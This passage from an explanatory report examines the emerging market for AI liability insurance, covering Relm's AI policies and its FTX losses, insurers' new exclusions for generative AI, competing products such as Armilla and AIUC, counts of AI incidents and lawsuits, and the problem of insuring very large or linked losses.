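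In some ways, AI risk should be easier to insure than cyber risk. An insurer can run a model on thousands of test cases before selling a policy, but it can't run a comparable test of how real hackers would attack a client. Companies can log what their AI systems did, which helps to establish the cause of a loss. Many AI claims will also be of familiar kinds, such as negligence or discrimination, and insurers already know the usual legal costs of those.

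But the data may go out of date quickly. A developer can replace a model several times during a one-year policy, and the old version's claims record may be of little use in predicting claims from the new one. Cyber insurers also benefited from laws that require companies to report data breaches. Far fewer laws require a company to report that its chatbot gave bad advice, so many AI failures will never be counted in any statistics.

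The hardest part of judging AI risk is estimating the chance of linked losses among policyholders that share a supplier. An insurer that covers 200 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, expects to pay $2 million that year. If the claims are unrelated, the chance of ten or more in a year is about 1 in 25,000.

Now suppose 100 of the companies build on the same model, and all their risk comes from a 1% chance that a bad update breaks it for everyone. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but in about one year in a hundred the insurer owes $100 million or more. Relm's reported assets for 2025 were only a little over twice that $100 million. An insurer that looked only at average losses would charge the same premium in both cases.

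A real failure would probably be less uniform, because some companies would catch the fault, others would use the model for something unimportant, and many losses would fall below the retention. Cyber insurers have the same problem to a degree. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

An insurer can limit the damage by recording which supplier each client depends on and capping the total cover it sells to clients of any one supplier. Relm's published list of review items includes the type of model but not its supplier. Its underwriters may well ask about the supplier anyway, since Davies says they need "a solid understanding of the full stack". Relm has not announced a cap on total cover per supplier.

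### FTX as a test of the method

Relm had been insuring crypto companies for more than two years when the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. On 7 December, The Royal Gazette's *FTX-exposed Relm Insurance remains committed to digital asset sector* named the two FTX companies that Relm insured: West Realm Shires Inc., known as FTX.US, and FTX Australia Pty Ltd. Ziolkowski later said that both were outside the holding company structure. Relm also insured other businesses in trouble because of their ties to FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so it faced the problem of linked losses on a small scale.

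Ziolkowski was fairly open about the failure. He told Captive International that it "took us by surprise" and that an insurer in a new sector will have "some misses" despite its checks. In the 2023 profile he said Relm had "plenty of due diligence" to support the two companies as going concerns. Professional investors had put billions of dollars into FTX and missed the problem too. Still, an insurer that judges each company on the information it provides can be misled by a dishonest one. With AI, an insurer can at least test the product itself, if it has the staff and access.

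Relm's exposure to FTX was modest. Protos' *Bermuda-based insurer Relm distances itself from FTX fallout* puts its policies with companies related to FTX and Alameda at a reported total of more than $15 million, about 16% of Relm's assets at the end of 2022. That total is the cover Relm had sold, and its payments may have been much smaller. The Insurer's *Industry on alert over potential FTX losses amid crypto fallout* reported that Relm led FTX's directors and officers, general liability, and errors and omissions cover.

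Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, asked a bankruptcy court to let him use up to $10 million of the D&O cover for his legal bills. The Block's *Judge* (2023) names Relm and Beazley as FTX's insurers and reports that the judge refused the request on 12 April 2023 for lack of evidence but left him free to try again. *FTX Proceedings Highlight D&O Issues Amid Bankruptcy* (Fehling and Paget, 2023) reports that FTX's creditors argued that the policy also excluded coin offerings, alleged securities violations and criminal acts. The judge did not rule on that argument.

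It is hard to find a specific change that Relm made to its underwriting afterwards. In December 2022, other insurers were adding exclusions for losses linked to FTX. Ziolkowski told Carrier Management that if Relm had to add a crypto or regulatory exclusion, "we're just not going to offer the coverage." In Relm Insurance's *Relm CEO Featured in Wall Street Journal*, he said the answer to bad exchanges was to check diligently for good ones, which is much the same method as before. Relm did spread its risk more widely. In September 2023, Bermuda:Re+ILS's *Relm* described it as diversifying into areas such as alternative therapies and online gaming.

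The final cost of FTX to Relm is not public. Relm set aside part of its general reserve for known and unknown claims but did not disclose the amount. When The Block asked about the case in April 2023, Ziolkowski declined to discuss individual clients. Relm's reported assets grew in 2023, so it could evidently bear the losses.

A later crypto case offers a rare look at how Relm handles a claim. Relm provided D&O insurance for Compute North, a bankrupt bitcoin mining company whose trustee sued its former directors and officers. The trustee offered to settle for $5.5 million, and the judge wrote that Relm did not tell the people it insured about the offer, according to The Texas Lawbook. Relm then declined a second offer of $4.65 million. Bloomberg Law's *Defunct Crypto Mining Firm’s Trustee Loses Bid to Compel Insurer* reported in December 2025 that the judge considered the trustee's demand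 reasonable but had no power under Texas law to make Relm accept it.

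## Other insurers: who excludes AI and who covers it

Suppose an American furniture shop renews its general liability insurance in March 2026. The new policy excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, but the owner signs without reading it closely. That summer, a customer assembles a bookcase using instructions the owner drafted with a chatbot. It falls on him and he sues. The shop's 2025 policy would probably have covered the lawsuit, but under the 2026 policy the insurer can refuse to pay.

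### How an exclusion gets into an ordinary policy

The new page would probably be a standard form. Most American general liability insurers build their policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of the three forms:

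- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) that arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

An insurer that wants to use one of these forms usually files it with state regulators and then adds it to policies as they renew.

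The phrase "arising out of" can exclude more than a buyer expects. American courts often require only a loose causal link, though some read the phrase more narrowly in an exclusion. The furniture shop's insurer could therefore refuse to pay even if the owner had checked the instructions and a weak bracket was partly responsible for the bookcase falling.

ISO's definition of generative AI is also broad. It includes any machine-learning model "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that misses a fault and passes thousands of defective products. Most engineers wouldn't call that system generative, but an insurer could argue that "pass" counts as a response.

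Some insurers have written their own, broader clauses. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which cites the Financial Times. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats. It found that ISO's published wording directly captures only 3 of them, but warned that the wording's practical reach is probably wider. It counted 39 for one WR Berkley exclusion, written for directors' and officers' (D&O), E&O and fiduciary policies.

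A buyer can also lose AI cover without any clause that mentions AI. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers may narrow a definition or revise the base form instead of adding an AI exclusion. For example, an insurer could redefine an accountant's "professional services" as work that a qualified person performs. An accountant who searched the policy for "artificial intelligence" would not find the change, and might learn of it only after a claim.

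### How far the exclusions have spread

By July 2026, US regulators had approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers had filed, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Approval allows an insurer to use a form but doesn't require it to. In August, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were filing to use ISO's three forms, and she thought they would probably go on to adopt them.

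*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI. In November, however, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability and E&O policies. There appears to be no public count of the policies that contain one. By late 2026, AI exclusions were most likely common in insurers' filings but still absent from most policies.

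Each new exclusion creates the kind of gap in coverage that PONTAAI is meant to fill and that Ziolkowski says he looks for. The three kinds of harm in CG 40 47 roughly match entries on PONTAAI's list of eight, so the furniture shop could turn to Relm if its chatbot's instructions counted as a failure of AI. PONTAAI is less suited to filling the gaps left by the broader D&O exclusions, because investors often sue companies for exaggerating what their AI can do, and none of the eight kinds of liability obviously covers that.

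It's uncertain how many companies will pay to fill these gaps. Trout and colleagues report that Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand" from companies that want their cover back. They also cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But the respondents weren't committing to buy anything. And if the furniture shop pays $5,000 a year for general liability, 10% more is only $500, which may not be enough for a separate policy.

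### Relm's competitors

Relm was early in this market but not first. According to Leung and colleagues, Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2024 the insurer Axa XL added generative AI to its cyber cover, and Vouch, an MGA for start-ups, launched AI insurance. Relm launched its AI policies in January 2025, about three months before Armilla, an AI insurance specialist, and six months before the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced itself.

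Leung and colleagues list 14 AI products but omit Relm's, so the list is incomplete. But they describe none of the 14 as DIC cover over a company's other policies, so that structure may be the most original part of Relm's offer.

| Seller | What it insures | Published limit | Who carries the risk | Checks on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relm | Liability of AI vendors and users, and users' own losses | None for the three AI policies | Relm, or Bridgehaven in Britain | Review of the applicant; no testing announced |
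| Armilla | Liability for AI errors and failures | $25 million | Chaucer, Axis Capital | Technical evaluation |
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | $50 million | Outside insurers | Audit against its own standard |
| Coalition | AI-related incidents, within a cyber policy | No separate AI figure | Coalition | None stated |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A vendor's performance guarantee | Set for each guarantee | Munich Re | Reporting during the policy |

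Munich Re's aiSure insures the accuracy guarantees that vendors make to their customers. Ordinary E&O insurers may refuse to cover claims over broken guarantees of this kind.

Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA), so its coverage limit depends on the insurers behind it. One of them, Chaucer, operates at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks. Armilla's limit for each organisation rose to $25 million in January 2026. Armilla says it examines a system's architecture, training data, controls and setting before setting a price, because past claims are a limited guide to AI risk.

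AIUC goes furthest in linking cover to testing, tying its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard that it wrote and updates every quarter. To deal with invented answers, for instance, the standard requires safeguards such as filters that compare an answer with its sources, and the product must pass a third party's evaluation. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, note that insurers can refuse a claim if compliance with a standard has lapsed. A buyer therefore has reason to ask what happens if the product fails its next quarterly test.

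A test can't replace the applicant review that Relm emphasises. As Trout and colleagues point out, an agent that trades shares for a broker is far riskier than one that summarises documents for a law firm, even if both use the same certified model. There is also no evidence yet that testing reduces claims. When Leung and colleagues wrote, Armilla and AIUC had each sold this insurance for less than two years, and none of the AI products in their study had a published claims record.

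Coalition's approach is the easiest for a small business because its base cyber policy has included AI cover since 2025. In December 2025 it also announced an endorsement that pays for the response to a deepfake, though not necessarily for money stolen with one.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of an underlying model, such as outages and defects, because one failure could lead to many linked claims. RESCAAI covers such failures. If other insurers follow that advice, RESCAAI will be more useful to buyers but more dangerous for Relm, which carries the risk itself, in Bermuda.

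### What the incident and lawsuit counts show

Deepfakes and copyright lawsuits dominate the study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits that Sellers described in October 2026. Other counts show the same leading harms. Fraud using synthetic media was the largest category in a spring 2026 report by the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported AI failures and harms. The consulting firm J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) counted 42 new AI lawsuits from April to June, up 35% from the previous quarter.

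Businesses that merely use AI are nearly absent from the 713-incident study, perhaps partly because of how cases come to light. Newspapers report a deepfake of a celebrity or a lawsuit against OpenAI, but they rarely hear about a logistics firm that quietly paid a client $80,000 because its planning tool chose bad routes. If the client did sue, its lawyers might call the mistake negligence and never mention AI.

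*Visible to the Court* (2026), which compares recorded AI incidents with US federal court opinions, provides some support for this explanation. The category covering AI safety problems, failures and limitations makes up 26% of the incidents but has no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance make up 15% of the incidents, compared with about 5% for similar topics in the opinions. The evidence is partial because many lawsuits settle without a written opinion or go to state courts.

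According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, counted more than 700 generative AI lawsuits in the United States from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that businesses using other companies' AI tools bear most of the risk. Testudo has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI liability insurance, but a business may still carry a risk under its contracts for years before anyone sues.

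The same report puts the growth in lawsuits from 2021 to 2025 at 978%, or nearly eleven times as many. This growth is less alarming than it sounds because there were few generative AI products to sue over in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Incident counts have grown more slowly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Incidents rose about 55% in 2025, while Trout and colleagues say that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300%, so incidents per dollar of AI spending may well have fallen.

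These counts suggest a clearer market for NOVAAI than for PONTAAI, because companies that make AI products are being sued and companies that use them mostly aren't, or not visibly. But the largest copyright cases are about training data, and a small vendor that builds on someone else's model is less exposed to those. Leung and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise in their terms to protect customers against some intellectual property claims, which reduces the need for insurance against those claims. Demand for PONTAAI could still grow, since Carolino (2026), in *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*, reported that J.S. Held saw litigation moving away from how companies build AI.

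The counts are of little use for pricing without the number of companies at risk. Suppose 200,000 businesses use AI and together face 20 claims a year, each costing $2 million. The average cost is $200 per business. If another 180 claims end in private settlements of the same size, the true cost is $2,000 per business, and an insurer that relied on the public record would charge far too little.

Sellers of AI cover haven't followed the incident data closely. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no recorded incidents of drift. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may still be common, since people rarely report a model that gets slightly worse each month.

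### Do businesses need a separate AI policy?

Some lawyers and insurers see AI as a new cause of familiar kinds of loss. Fenwick argues that cover usually depends on the kind of claim rather than the technology. Discrimination by a hiring tool belongs under employment practices insurance, and a software failure belongs under technology E&O. Fenwick also calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. Snape (2026) reported in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that AI claims were already reaching lawyers' ordinary malpractice insurance.

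Even so, existing policies leave gaps. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* concludes that general liability policies most likely cover physical harm from AI, but that most liability policies exclude discrimination. Employment practices insurance covers discrimination only in employment. If a bank's model turned down loan applicants because of their race, the bank might have no policy that pays. PONTAAI's list includes discrimination, so this gap is one of the better arguments for buying it.

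Sellers of separate cover reply that AI brings new kinds of loss. The Gallagher Re report lists invented answers, biased algorithms and model drift as risks outside standard policies. Gallagher Re's parent company, the broker Gallagher, says traditional policies are unlikely to cover the new risks adequately. This is too sweeping, because a malpractice policy that doesn't mention AI would probably pay when a lawyer files a brief with an invented precedent.

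The case for buying separate AI cover is much stronger once an insurer adds an exclusion, because even familiar kinds of loss are then uncovered. For most offices, an exclusion in an E&O policy would matter more than ISO's forms for general liability, because AI is more likely to give a client bad advice than to injure one. The cheapest remedy may be to ask the current insurer to remove or narrow the exclusion, or to move to one of the many insurers that don't yet use one. PONTAAI makes more sense for a company that has tried this without success, or that has several policies with different AI exclusions.

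### Claims that are too large for the market

The largest published limit for a standalone AI policy is AIUC's $50 million. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over training data, the largest copyright settlement in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). That is 30 times AIUC's limit and 60 times Armilla's. A large company can combine policies from several insurers, but the published limits of all the sellers in the table add up to far less than $1.5 billion. Some of the settlement might not have been insurable, since insurers commonly exclude the knowing use of material without permission.

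Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest business users of AI will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than those published, which implies between $500 million and $5 billion. They think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. AIUC would benefit if insurers did so, and the forecast looks optimistic for a market that still has no public claims record.

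Linked losses are even harder to insure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses across many insurers if one such supplier's model fails.

It is unclear how much insurance the developers of the most advanced models have been able to buy, or on what terms. If they could buy only up to the limits insurers have published, a developer would have to pay nearly all of a claim of several billion dollars itself. Trout and colleagues propose a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own and use to cover one another's catastrophic losses. American nuclear power companies have one, but there are only a few leading AI developers to share the cost. If five of them split a $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion.

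Probably only a government could cover losses above some level. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage, with difficulty, catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. For nuclear accidents, US law provides three layers of coverage: ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. AI developers have no comparable scheme, so the victims of a very large AI accident might recover only what the responsible company could afford.
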